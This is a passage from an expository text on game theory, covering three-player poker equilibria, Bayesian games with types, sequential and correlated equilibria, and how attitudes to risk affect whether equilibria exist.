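The deck contains only high and low cards, in equal numbers, and is so large that the eight possible deals to three players are equally likely. Each player antes an amount a. Player 1 can open with a bet of b or pass. If player 1 passes, player 2 has the same choice, and then player 3 does if player 2 also passes. Once somebody opens, the other two in turn either call with a bet of b or fold and lose their antes. If everyone passes, the players take back their antes. Otherwise, the highest card among those who bet wins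 the pot, and players who tie for highest split it.

Betting can proceed in 13 ways, so with eight deals there are 104 possible plays. The three players have 81, 100 and 256 pure strategies. Folding a high card is always a mistake, but ruling it out still leaves them with 18, 20 and 32. Describing a profile of mixed strategies then takes 17 + 19 + 31 = 67 independent numbers.

Nash and Shapley instead used what they called behaviour coefficients, each of which is the probability that a player bets in a particular situation. Each player can face eight such situations, four with each type of card, so the three players have 24 coefficients in total, or 15 if nobody folds a high card. They warn in a footnote that the method is legitimate only if each player's information keeps growing during the game, which is the idea of perfect recall.

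When the ante equals the bet, the game has only one equilibrium. Everyone calls with a high card and folds with a low one when somebody else has opened. The probabilities of opening, if nobody has opened yet, are:

| | With a high card | With a low card |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 0.308 | 0 |
| **Player 2** | 0.826 | 0.044 |
| **Player 3** | 1 | 0.635 |

Player 1 usually passes with a high card and waits to call, a tactic that poker players call sandbagging. Player 3 often bluffs after two passes. If player 3 has a low card and both others have passed, passing would recover the ante, for a payoff of 0. Bluffing wins the other two antes if both opponents have low cards.

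If one or both opponents have a high card, player 3's bluff is called and player 3 loses the ante and the bet, 2a in total. Player 1 passes with 69.2 percent of high cards and all low ones, so after a pass, player 1 has a low card with probability 1/1.692, or about 0.591. After player 2 passes, the probability that player 2 has a low card is 0.956/(0.174 + 0.956), or about 0.846. The probability that both have low cards is the product of these, ½. A bluff therefore has an expected payoff of ½ × 2a − ½ × 2a = 0, and player 3 is indifferent between bluffing and passing. If the first two players passed high cards less often, player 3 would always bluff.

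The expected payoffs are about −0.0735a for player 1, −0.0479a for player 2 and 0.1214a for player 3. Nash and Shapley attribute player 3's advantage to the power to end the betting by passing. They also observe that moving first is a distinct handicap in this game.

#### An indifferent player who affects the others

The equilibrium depends on the size of the ante relative to the bet. When the ante is less than about 0.7 times the bet, players 1 and 2 use the same strategy and have the same negative expected payoff. When it is more than four times the bet, every player's expected payoff is zero, because each can guarantee at least zero by always betting.

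When the ante is about 1.04 times the bet, there is a family of equilibria that differ only in player 2's strategy. Player 2 is indifferent among these strategies and expects −0.0475a from each, but the choice affects how the other two players divide the money. Player 1's expected payoff ranges from −0.0755a to −0.0826a, and player 3 gains whatever player 1 loses. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where all equilibria have the same payoffs.

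With equal ante and bet, players 1 and 2 could also collude to hold player 3 to an expected payoff of a/64 (about 0.0156a) instead of 0.1214a. Nash and Shapley found that players 1 and 3 would have to correlate their random choices to collude as well as possible. Like the partners showing coins in separate rooms, a coalition lacks perfect recall, because player 3 acts without knowing the card player 1 saw.

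### Changing two choices together

To find an equilibrium, Nash and Shapley first calculated how a player's expected payoff changes when one of that player's coefficients rises and the others stay fixed. In equilibrium, this rate of change must be zero for a coefficient strictly between 0 and 1. It can't be positive for a coefficient of 0 or negative for a coefficient of 1, since the player would then gain by changing the coefficient.

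They warned that a profile can meet all these conditions without being an equilibrium, because a player might still gain by changing two or more coefficients at once. A player's expected payoff is linear in the probabilities of a mixed strategy taken together, but it can include products of two or more behaviour coefficients, even though it is linear in each one separately.

The earlier example of a player who can stop for 1 or continue, and then stop for 0 or continue for 2, shows the difference. If x and y are the probabilities of continuing at the first and second decisions, the expected payoff is

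(1 − x) + 2xy.

Starting from x = y = 0, raising x alone lowers the payoff and raising y alone has no effect, but raising both to 1 increases the payoff from 1 to 2. Changing both is a unilateral deviation because the same player chooses x and y.

This can't happen in the bluffing game with a die, where player 1 makes at most one decision per play, but it can in the poker game, where a player may pass and later have to call or fold. Nash and Shapley avoided the problem by showing that only one profile meets all the conditions when the bet is at least as large as the ante. Every equilibrium must meet these conditions, and Nash's theorem guarantees that the game has an equilibrium, so that profile must be the equilibrium.

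Even this small game took a lengthy calculation. Nash wrote in 1951 that analyzing much more complex games might be feasible only with approximate computational methods, and large poker games have since required such methods.

### Private knowledge as a chance move

A poker player doesn't know the opponent's cards but does know the rules, the deck and what each hand is worth. Game theorists call this imperfect information, meaning that the players know the game but haven't seen every move in it. Outside card games, players often know less about the game itself. A firm may not know its rival's costs, and so may not know the rival's payoffs, which is called incomplete information.

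Games with incomplete information seemed impossible to analyze because they lead to an endless series of guesses. Firm 1's best output depends on what it believes about firm 2's costs, on what it thinks firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, on what it thinks firm 2 thinks firm 1 believes, and so on. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I*, Harsanyi (1967) proposed replacing this series with an imaginary lottery at the start of the game.

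The lottery assigns each player a type, which is everything the player knows that the others may not. A firm's type could include its costs, its financial resources and what it has found out about its rival. Each player learns their own type but not the others', and all players know the lottery's probabilities. This turns a game with incomplete information into one with imperfect information, to which Nash equilibrium already applies. Game theorists call the result a Bayesian game because players use Bayes' rule to work out the probabilities of the other players' types from their own.

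For example, suppose Cournot's two firms face a price of 1 − q₁ − q₂. Firm 1's cost is 0.1 per unit, and firm 2's is 0 if a die roll is even and 0.2 if it is odd. Only firm 2 sees the roll. If its cost is c, its best quantity is (1 − c − q₁)/2. Firm 1 doesn't know c, so it responds to firm 2's average quantity and produces (0.9 − average q₂)/2.

In equilibrium, firm 1 produces 0.3, and firm 2 produces 0.35 if its cost is 0 and 0.25 if its cost is 0.2. If firm 1 could see an even roll, it would cut its output to about 0.267, and firm 2 would raise its output to about 0.367. Firm 2 would therefore like firm 1 to know when its cost is low. In the bluffing game, by contrast, player 1 is better off if the opponent can't see the roll.

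#### One player for each type

Harsanyi also described a version of the lottery that Reinhard Selten had suggested. In this version, a separate player represents each type, and everyone chooses a strategy before the lottery picks who will play. In the bluffing game, six people would stand in for player 1, one for each face of the die.

A plan for player 1 is a best response exactly when each of the six players that player 1 is split into chooses a best response, leaving aside any with zero probability of playing. This is because each of the six makes all the decisions that follow one roll, and no two of them play in the same round. Without these conditions, splitting a player could hide a gain from changing two choices together, as in the stop-or-continue example.

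Selten's version has a separate player for each type, so everyone can know their own type from the start. This also avoids having to assume a moment before players learn their types. A dice game has such a moment, before player 1 sees the roll, but a firm has none before it learns its own costs, and Harsanyi concedes that assuming one is unrealistic.

#### When no lottery fits

The single lottery is a substantial assumption because it requires every type's beliefs to come from one set of probabilities, called a common prior. Aumann and Brandenburger later needed a common prior for games with three or more players.

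Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, showed that if a suitable lottery exists, it is essentially unique. He recommended assuming that one exists unless there is a special reason not to, although his theory could also cover players whose beliefs no single lottery could produce. The recommendation is convenient, but it doesn't establish that real people who disagree would agree if they had the same information.

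### Beliefs at positions that play never reaches

Subgame perfection excludes empty threats in games with perfect information, but it can fail to exclude them when a roll is secret. In the earlier example, player 1 gets 1 by choosing B. Choosing T gives player 1 a payoff of 2 if player 2 answers R and 0 if player 2 answers L, so player 2's empty threat to answer L keeps player 1 at B.

Now suppose player 1 secretly rolls a die before choosing, and the roll doesn't affect anyone's payoff. After T, player 2 can't tell which number came up, so all six possible positions are in one information set. A subgame must contain all of an information set or none of it, so no subgame can start after the roll, and the only subgame is the whole game. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore subgame-perfect, including the one with the empty threat.

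Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, addressed this by adding beliefs to the description of an equilibrium. A belief assigns a probability to each position in an information set. In a sequential equilibrium, each player's strategy must be optimal from every information set onward, including those that play never reaches, given that player's beliefs and the other players' strategies. In the game with the irrelevant die, R gives player 2 a payoff of 1 and L gives 0 whatever the roll was, so R is better under any belief and the threat cannot be part of a sequential equilibrium.

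Bayes' rule determines the beliefs at any information set that play can reach. In the bluffing game, player 2 believes after a bet that player 1 is strong with probability 3/4, and with this belief the equilibrium is also sequential. But if player 1 never chooses T, Bayes' rule would require player 2 to divide zero by zero. Kreps and Wilson therefore suppose that players make small mistakes, so that every action has a positive probability and Bayes' rule applies everywhere. Beliefs are consistent if they are the limit of beliefs calculated this way as the probability of mistakes approaches zero.

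With these beliefs, we can also check one decision at a time, as we can with the one-shot deviation principle in games with perfect information. A player can evaluate a choice at an information set as if play had reached it, even if the player's own strategy prevents that.

Consistency still allows some strange beliefs. Suppose player 1's payoffs stay the same, but after T, player 2 gets 1 for choosing L if the roll was a 5 or 6, or for choosing R if it was lower, and otherwise 0. In one sequential equilibrium, player 1 always chooses T and player 2 chooses R, because a lower roll has probability 2/3. In another, player 1 always chooses B and player 2 plans to answer T with L, because player 2 would take T as a sign of a 5 or 6.

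Beliefs of this kind are consistent. If player 1 chooses T by mistake with probability ε after a 5 or 6 and ε² after a lower roll, then the probability that T followed a 5 or 6 is

2ε/(2ε + 4ε²) = 1/(1 + 2ε),

which approaches 1 as ε shrinks. But player 1's payoffs don't depend on the roll, so there is no obvious reason why mistakes should be more likely after a 6 than after a 1. If they were equally likely after every roll, player 2 would think a 5 or 6 had probability 1/3 and choose R. Sequential equilibrium requires player 2 to act sensibly given a belief, but often leaves open which belief is sensible.

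Even the meaning of consistency was hard to establish. In *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, Kreps and Ramey (1987) gave a counterexample to Kreps and Wilson's claim that a player with consistent beliefs could always explain an unexpected position by supposing that everyone had been following some other single strategy profile.

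## Dice rolls as signals for coordination

A dice roll can change what players do even if it doesn't affect anyone's payoff. The players only need to see all or part of the roll and expect one another to act on it.

### A coin that both players see

In the earlier game with options A and B, a match on A gives players 1 and 2 payoffs of 8 and 10, and a match on B gives them 10 and 8. Game theorists call this kind of game the battle of the sexes, after a story that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa published in 1957. A man and a woman want to spend the evening together, but he would rather see a prize fight and she would rather see a ballet. Each pure equilibrium favours one player, and the mixed equilibrium gives each player an expected payoff of only about 4.4.

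Suppose somebody tosses a coin in plain view before the players choose, and both plan to choose A after heads and B after tails. They always match, and each expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Neither can gain by deviating, because a player who departs from the plan after either result gets nothing.

The toss is a chance move, so it turns the original game into a larger one in which each player has four plans. The larger game has four pure equilibria, one for each plan, with both players following it. In two of them the players ignore the coin, and in another they reverse the meanings of heads and tails. The coin therefore helps only if the players already expect each other to read it the same way.

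A public coin can only select among equilibria of the original game, because once both players have seen the result, they face that same game. Aumann (1987) illustrates this in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* with a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect. A lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. If a coin decided who would be the lone defector, each player would get 3 on average, which is more than the 2 from mutual cooperation. But the player assigned to cooperate would get 0, and could get 1 by defecting.

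### Private signals

Players can sometimes do better if they see different signals that are related to each other. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, introduced the idea, which became known as correlated equilibrium. It is a Nash equilibrium of a game enlarged as follows:

1. A chance move selects an outcome, with probabilities that all the players know.
2. Each player privately receives a signal that depends on the outcome.
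3. The players choose their strategies in the original game.
4. Their payoffs depend on those choices and not on the signals.

The fourth step distinguishes these signals from Harsanyi's types, which can affect payoffs. Harsanyi treated a mixed strategy as a rule that turns a private signal into a choice, and Aumann extended this account by allowing the players' signals to be correlated (Sorin, 2023, *Aumann and Game Theory*).

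The signals could be colours, numbers or anything else, but it is enough to consider recommendations. If a player's equilibrium plan is to choose action a after a certain signal, a referee who knows the plan could instead advise the player to choose a. The player then knows no more than before, so no deviation becomes profitable. Every correlated equilibrium therefore has the same results as one in which a referee draws a strategy profile at random, privately tells each player their own part, and everyone follows the advice.

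Let p be the probabilities with which the referee draws profiles. Everyone is willing to obey if, for every player i, every recommendation aᵢ and every alternative bᵢ,

Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over everything the referee might have told the others. This is the obedience condition. It requires that, among the cases in which player i hears aᵢ, choosing aᵢ is on average at least as good as choosing bᵢ. A unilateral deviation is now a rule for disobeying, which can respond to the player's own recommendation but not to anybody else's.

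If the recommendations are independent, a player who hears one learns nothing about the others, and the obedience condition reduces to the condition for a mixed Nash equilibrium. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (2016) identifies this independence as the difference between Nash and correlated equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore a correlated equilibrium, and every finite game has at least one correlated equilibrium. Sergiu Hart and David Schmeidler proved this existence result directly in 1989, using linear duality instead of a fixed-point theorem.

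### Chicken with a referee

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or dare.

| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In each pure equilibrium, one driver dares and the other yields. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver yields with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 14/3 (about 4.67), and they crash with probability 1/9.

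Suppose instead that a referee secretly rolls a die and tells each player only their own action:

| Roll | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **1 or 2** | Yield | Yield |
| **3 or 4** | Dare | Yield |
| **5 or 6** | Yield | Dare |

If the referee tells player 1 to dare, player 1 knows that player 2 will yield, so obeying gives 7 and disobeying gives 6. If the referee tells player 1 to yield, the roll was a 1, 2, 5 or 6, and player 2 is equally likely to yield or dare. Player 1 then expects ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4 from obeying and ½ × 7 + ½ × 0 = 3.5 from disobeying. The same holds for player 2, so both obeying is an equilibrium, and each player expects (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5.

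Player 1 can also compare whole plans before the roll, assuming that player 2 obeys:

| Player 1's rule | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| **Obey** | 5 |
| **Always yield** | 4.67 |
| **Always dare** | 4.67 |
| **Do the opposite** | 4.33 |

This arrangement works only because the referee keeps the roll secret. If both players knew that the roll was a 1 or 2, each would expect the other to yield and would want to dare. With a public signal, the players can only average the payoffs of Nash equilibria, and no Nash equilibrium of this game gives them more than 28/3 in total, so they couldn't both expect 5.

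The referee can raise the payoffs further by telling both players to yield more often, but only up to a point. A player who dares after hearing "yield" gains 1 if the other yields and loses 2 if the other dares. A player told to yield will therefore obey only if the other is at most twice as likely to yield as to dare. Within this limit, the players' combined expected payoff is highest when the referee tells both to yield half the time and tells each to dare alone a quarter of the time, which gives each an expected payoff of 5.25.

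The players don't strictly need a referee. Osborne describes the same equilibrium using two partial views of a random event. With a die, player 1 could learn only whether the roll is in {3, 4}, and player 2 only whether it is in {5, 6}. Forges and Ray (2024) write in *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'* that, under suitable conditions, players can also achieve the same results by exchanging messages.

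In some games no signal can help. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player can ignore the signal and guarantee the value of the game, so neither can end up with less, and therefore neither can get more. Signals also can't help Cournot's firms when demand is linear and costs per unit are constant, because Cournot's equilibrium is then the only correlated equilibrium, according to a 1996 proof that Forges and Ray cite.

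### Do players randomise independently?

Nash's definition can accommodate a signal, such as a coin toss or a referee's message, if an analyst adds it to the game as a chance move and looks for Nash equilibria of the larger game. But analysts seldom know everything the players have seen. News, custom or the order in which people arrived could all coordinate their choices. Requiring players to randomise independently in the original table means assuming that no such signal affects what they do.

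The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) finds the pure equilibria of Chicken plausible when the players have some way to coordinate, and suggests that a tiny difference in their payoffs might be enough. The mixed equilibrium seems more plausible when they have no shared way to coordinate.

One of Schelling's examples is a meeting between two trucks loaded with dynamite on a road wide enough for one. Suppose that by local custom the driver who arrives second yields, and each driver arrives second half the time. Each then yields in 50 percent of meetings, just as if they had tossed coins. But if the coin tosses were independent, both drivers would go ahead in a quarter of meetings, which never happens under the custom. To test for independence, an observer therefore has to record how often each combination of choices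 occurs, not only how often each driver yields.

Moreno and Wooders ran such a test in 1998 with their three-player version of Matching Pennies, in which players 1 and 2 win if all three coins match. If those two secretly agree on a randomly chosen side and player 3 tosses a coin, each player's expected payoff is 0. This is a correlated equilibrium, and players 1 and 2 can't improve on it together because no joint plan can match player 3's toss more than half the time. Moreno and Wooders let people send each other private or public messages before playing. Forges and Ray report that the results fit a correlated equilibrium that withstands joint deviations and clearly rejected Nash equilibrium.

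Other experiments have used a referee to recommend moves to the players. In a game of Chicken that John Duffy and Nick Feltovich studied in 2010, people followed about 75 percent of recommendations when obeying was an equilibrium and 53 percent when it wasn't. In a later experiment by Bone and colleagues, people followed 75 percent of private recommendations to yield but only 65 percent of those to dare, although obeying was worth the same amount in both cases. These experiments show that people often use a signal that someone gives them and explains. They are weaker evidence that people coordinate on signals they happen to notice.

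Osborne points out that in most correlated equilibria obeying is strictly better than disobeying, which is never true for a player who mixes in a Nash equilibrium. But he notes that correlated equilibrium has had few applications.

### Aumann's Bayesian argument

In a 1987 paper, Aumann defends correlated equilibrium without relying on a referee. The Bayesian view of rationality holds that people assign probabilities to everything they are unsure about, including what other players will do. Aumann therefore starts with a set of possible states of the world, each specifying every player's choice and everything else that matters. Players know their own choices and may know other things too.

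He then assumes that the players have a common prior, so their probabilities differ only because they have different information. He also assumes that every player is rational in every state, meaning that their choice maximises their expected payoff given what they know. It follows that the probabilities of the possible strategy profiles form a correlated equilibrium.

The proof starts with all the states in which player 1 yields in Chicken. Player 1 may know different things in different states, but in none of them would daring have a higher expected payoff than yielding, so daring is no better on average across these states. This is the obedience condition, with player 1's own choice in place of the referee's recommendation. The same argument applies to every other choice and player, and the common prior ensures that all the averages use the same probabilities.

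Conversely, any correlated equilibrium can arise among rational players in this way. *Universally Measurable Sets and Correlated Equilibria* (2026) proves both directions in a setting that allows infinitely many strategies.

According to Aumann, the information that player 1's choice carries about player 2's comes from whatever led player 1 to make that choice. Switching from yielding to daring wouldn't change what player 1 knows or what player 2 does, so the obedience condition uses the same probabilities for both actions.

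No player needs to randomise, as in Aumann and Brandenburger's theorems, and the players' choices need not be independent. Aumann calls mixed Nash equilibria "quite special and rather unnatural" because they require players to act as if they knew what the others believed about them. In the Chicken example, after hearing "dare", player 1 is certain that player 2 will yield, but after hearing "yield", player 1 thinks the chance is only one half. If the referee tells player 2 to yield, player 2 can't know which of these beliefs player 1 holds. The players therefore don't meet one of Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions for Nash equilibrium, which is that they know each other's conjectures.

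### The objection to a common prior

The weak point of Aumann's argument is the assumption of a common prior, which he admits does not follow from the Bayesian approach. Leonard Savage, whose theory of rational choice Aumann uses, allowed that two reasonable people with the same evidence could have different degrees of confidence in the same proposition. *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (2015) also cites Stephen Morris's objection that it makes little sense to let people have their own beliefs and then require those beliefs to be the same.

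Aumann argues that probabilities are unlike tastes. It makes sense to ask an expert how likely something is, but not what one's tastes should be, and we criticise people who let their wishes affect their judgement. He sees no rational basis for people who have always had the same information to disagree about probabilities.

This is more convincing for dice than for people, because players can examine a die or roll it many times. Hédoin (2016) argues in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* that the right probability for another person's choice depends on that person's beliefs, which depend in turn on what they think others believe. Even a rule for choosing sensible probabilities is useful to a player only if they expect others to follow it too.

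Faruk Gul raised a different problem in a 1998 comment, reprinted as *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (2023). If the prior describes what players believed at an actual earlier time, they must have had probabilities then for their own future choices, and it isn't clear why everyone's probabilities would have agreed. If there was no such time, the prior is only a mathematical device, and it's hard to say what it means to assume that players share it.

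Aumann replied that the earlier stage can be hypothetical. He proved that people must have a common prior if those with the same information always assign the same probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule. Hédoin considers this close to circular, because the first condition is essentially the assumption in dispute. He finds it more plausible that a common prior comes from belonging to the same community. The philosopher and economist Herbert Gintis similarly compared social norms to a choreographer who tells each person what to do. On this view, a correlated equilibrium depends on a shared culture as well as rationality.

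Without a common prior, rationality rules out very little. Aumann gives a zero-sum game with these payoffs for player 1:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **M** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **B** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The best strategies are T and L, and player 1 should win 1. But suppose both players expect each other to avoid T and L. Player 1 thinks either M or B would give a 2/3 chance of landing on a 9, while player 2 thinks either C or R would give a 2/3 chance of landing on a −9. Player 1 then expects to win 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 9 = 3 from player 2, compared with 2 from T. Player 2 also expects to win 3 from player 1, compared with 2 from L. Both are choosing rationally given their beliefs.

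An outsider could profit from this disagreement by selling each player a ticket. Player 1 should be willing to pay 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if the result is a 9, and player 2 should be willing to pay the same for one that pays 1 if it is a −9. The outsider collects 1.2 and pays out 1 whatever the result. *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (Nau and McCardle, 1990) extends the principle that rules out such sure profits to the players' joint behaviour. This also leads to correlated equilibrium, with a weaker assumption about a common prior than Aumann's.

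## Attitudes to risk

In the dice games so far, losing 2 was twice as bad as losing 1. This is true for players who care only about their average winnings, but many people would give up some money to avoid the chance of a large loss. Expected utility can represent both attitudes. Osborne gives the example of a person whose best, middle and worst outcomes have payoffs of 10, 9 and 0. This person prefers getting the middle outcome for certain to any gamble between the best and worst outcomes in which the best has a probability below 9/10. If the middle payoff is 1 instead of 9, the person prefers the gamble whenever the best outcome has a probability above 1/10.

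The definition of equilibrium is the same for cautious players, but different deviations are worth making.

### Bluffing when large losses hurt more

In the bluffing game with a die, a player who folds loses 1. If a bet is called, player 1 wins 2 with a strong roll and loses 2 with a weak one. Suppose both players now assign a utility of −3 to a loss of 2, and the other payoffs stay the same.

When player 1 has a weak roll and the opponent calls 60 percent of bets, a bluff has an expected payoff of 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 1 = −0.8 in money, which is better than losing 1 by folding. Its expected utility is 0.6 × (−3) + 0.4 × 1 = −1.4, which is worse than folding. Switching from folding to bluffing is therefore a profitable deviation for a player who maximizes expected money, but not for one who fears large losses.

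To find the new equilibrium, let c be the probability that player 2 calls and b the probability that player 1 bluffs with a weak roll. Player 1 is indifferent between bluffing and folding when

−3c + (1 − c) = −1,

so c = 1/2, down from 2/3. If s is the probability that a bettor has a strong roll, player 2 is indifferent between calling and folding when

−3s + 2(1 − s) = −1,

so s = 3/5. Since s = 1/(1 + 2b), b is 1/3, up from 1/6.

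It may seem odd that player 1 bluffs twice as often after becoming more afraid of losing. Changing one player's feelings at a time shows why:

| Who feels a loss of 2 as −3 | Bluffs with weak rolls | Calls | Player 1's average winnings in money |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 1/6 | 2/3 | −1/9 |
| **Only player 1** | 1/6 | 1/2 | −1/9 |
| **Only player 2** | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/9 |
| **Both** | 1/3 | 1/2 | −1/18 |

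As in other mixed equilibria, each player's mixture depends on the other player's utility. If only player 1 is risk-averse, player 1 bluffs as often as before, and player 2 calls less because fewer calls are enough to deter extra bluffs. If only player 2 is risk-averse, player 1 can bluff more before calling becomes worthwhile. Judging by Goeree and Holt's experiment, though, real players might well bluff less when they are risk-averse.

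The game is still zero-sum in money, but not in utility. Both players would rather toss a coin for 1 than for 2, because each values the first toss at 0 and the second at ½ × 2 + ½ × (−3) = −½. In a zero-sum game, the players can never share such a preference. The minimax theorem therefore no longer applies, but Nash's theorem does, because each player's expected utility is still linear in the probabilities.

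### When players dislike randomising

Some preferences don't fit any utility function. In Osborne's version of Allais's lotteries, many people prefer 2 million dollars for certain to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of 10 million, an 89 percent chance of 2 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 percent chance of 10 million to an 11 percent chance of 2 million. The second pair of options is the first with an 89 percent chance of 2 million replaced by an 89 percent chance of nothing in both options, so under the independence condition the preference shouldn't reverse. Osborne notes that these choices were hypothetical, and that people rarely make such choices in experiments with affordable stakes.

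Without independence, a player who is indifferent between two strategies may still dislike tossing a coin between them. Crawford (1990), in *Equilibrium without Independence*, showed that such a player can leave a game without any equilibrium. His example is a game in which player 2 pays player 1 one prize at the top left, a different prize at the bottom right and nothing elsewhere. With prizes of 1 and 4, player 1's winnings are:

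| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 4 |

Suppose that player 2 cares only about average money, while player 1 values a gamble at its average minus one-fifth of its variance. (The variance is the average squared distance from the average.) If player 2 chooses L with probability 2/3, player 1 values the two strategies equally:

- T has an average of 2/3 and a variance of 2/9, so its value is 2/3 − 2/45 = 28/45.
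- B has an average of 4/3 and a variance of 32/9, so its value is 4/3 − 32/45 = 28/45.

A coin toss between T and B is worth only 27/45. Its variance is the average of the two strategies' variances plus 1/9. The 1/9 arises because the toss also decides whether player 1 gets the gamble with the lower or higher mean. Player 1 therefore prefers either strategy to the coin toss.

This happens whenever T and B have different averages. They have the same average only if player 2 chooses L with probability 4/5, and then T is strictly better because its variance is lower. Player 1 therefore never has a reason to randomise. But no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium either, because the best responses form a cycle, as in Matching Pennies.

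Equal prizes are an exception. If both prizes were 1, each player could play each strategy half the time, and neither could change the distribution of winnings by deviating. Crawford thinks such cases are extremely rare.

It isn't clear how many people dislike randomising. Crawford cites an experiment by Coombs and Huang in which 45 percent of observations were inconsistent with expected utility. Of these, 59 percent fitted a liking for mixtures and 41 percent a dislike of them. Nash's theorem extends to players who like mixtures, so an equilibrium still exists when players have that preference.

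### Equilibrium in beliefs

Crawford's remedy drops the requirement that players be as uncertain about their own choices as their opponents are. In an equilibrium in beliefs, each player assigns positive probability only to the other's best responses, and the players know each other's beliefs.

In the game with prizes of 1 and 4, player 1 believes that player 2 will choose L with probability 2/3, and player 2 believes that player 1 will choose T with probability 4/5. Given these beliefs, T and B are both best responses for player 1, who picks one of them. Player 2 is also indifferent, because the expected loss is 4/5 × 1 from L and 1/5 × 4 from R, which both equal 4/5.

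Every finite game has an equilibrium in beliefs if the players' preferences are continuous. If no player dislikes randomising, an equilibrium in beliefs is the same as a Nash equilibrium. The result from the bluffing game also holds for equilibrium in beliefs. If player 1 cared only about average money, player 2's belief about player 1 would still be 4/5, while player 1's belief about player 2 would rise from 2/3 to 4/5.

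Aumann and Brandenburger later interpreted mixed strategies in a similar way, and *Epistemic conditions for equilibrium in beliefs without independence* extends their theorem to a large class of preferences that violate expected utility. As in their theorem, only the beliefs have to be in equilibrium, so Crawford's model doesn't predict how often player 1 will choose T or B.

### Which attitudes to risk break existence

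Fiat and Papadimitriou (2010), in *When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers*, compared six things a player might try to maximise:

| The player maximises | Does every finite game have a Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|
| The average payoff | Yes |
| The average plus the variance | Yes |
| The probability of getting more than a set amount | Yes |
| The average minus the variance | No |
| The amount the player gets with at least 95 percent probability | No |
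| The midpoint between the best and worst possible payoffs | No |

The third is a form of expected utility, because the player in effect gets 1 for exceeding the set amount and 0 otherwise. Adding the variance is safe because randomising can only increase variance, which these players like.

Fiat and Papadimitriou prove that almost all games have no mixed equilibrium if the players are risk-averse, meaning that they value any mixture of two different gambles at less than the average of the gambles' separate values. Some pure strategy is then always better than the mixture, as in Crawford's example. The frightened players in the bluffing game are risk-averse in the usual sense of fearing large losses, but their utilities are linear in the probabilities, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

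For players it does apply to, only pure equilibria remain, except in games where payoffs coincide in special ways. When payoffs are drawn at random, about 37 percent of large games have no pure equilibrium, and therefore none at all. These games also have no ε-equilibrium if ε is small enough. Even correlated equilibria can fail to exist, for example when players of Crawford's game maximise the midpoint between their best and worst payoffs.

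Deciding whether a game has an equilibrium is also hard. Fiat and Papadimitriou proved that the problem is NP-complete for two players who maximise their average payoff minus its variance, so a fast general method for solving it would also solve many other problems for which no fast method is known. Their proof turns a logical formula into a game. If some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, the players can reach an equilibrium by randomising over the parts of that assignment. Otherwise, they are left with a version of Crawford's game, which has no equilibrium. Mavronicolas (2015), in *The Complexity of Equilibria for Risk-Modeling Valuations*, proved similar hardness results for players who minimise their average cost plus its variance or standard deviation.

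### Prospect theory

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose, has two main parts. First, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and weigh losses more than equal gains. Second, they give too much weight to small probabilities of extreme outcomes. Only the second part conflicts with expected utility.

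Phade and Anantharam (2020), in *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players*, describe a player, Alice, who gives a probability p of the best prize a weight of

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.6).

Suppose Alice treats a 1 percent chance as if it were about 8 percent. She prefers a 34 percent chance of 20,000 dollars to a 17 percent chance of 30,000 dollars. She would like it even better if a machine chose the first gamble with probability 16/17 and the second with probability 1/17, because this adds a 1 percent chance of 30,000 dollars. But if the machine picked the second gamble and told her, she would want to switch to the first. She therefore benefits from randomising only if she can commit to the result.

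Such preferences can also rule out an equilibrium. In one of Phade and Anantharam's games, the payoffs are:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **B** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |

Player 2 maximises expected payoff and is willing to randomise only if player 1 chooses T half the time. Player 1 weights probabilities as Alice does, but with an exponent of 0.5. If player 2 chooses R with probability below about 0.34, player 1's best response is to choose T for certain. Above that probability, player 1's best response is to choose B at least 99.6 percent of the time, which leaves at most a very small chance of getting 4. Because player 1 never wants to choose T half the time, the game has no equilibrium in which both players randomise deliberately.

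Kerim Keskin proved in 2016 that an equilibrium always exists if each player instead picks a definite action and the probabilities describe only what the other player expects. In this game, player 2 thinks T and B equally likely, and player 1 expects L with probability 0.62, rather than ½ as with ordinary expected payoffs. Phade and Anantharam proved that an equilibrium also exists if players can use randomising machines and the others are unsure which machine each has chosen.

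### Aversion to other players' randomness

In *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024) keep Nash's mixed strategies but assume that players dislike the uncertainty from their opponents and not the uncertainty from their own randomising. Every finite game then has a risk-averse equilibrium if the players use convex risk measures, a standard family from finance, and a continuity condition holds.

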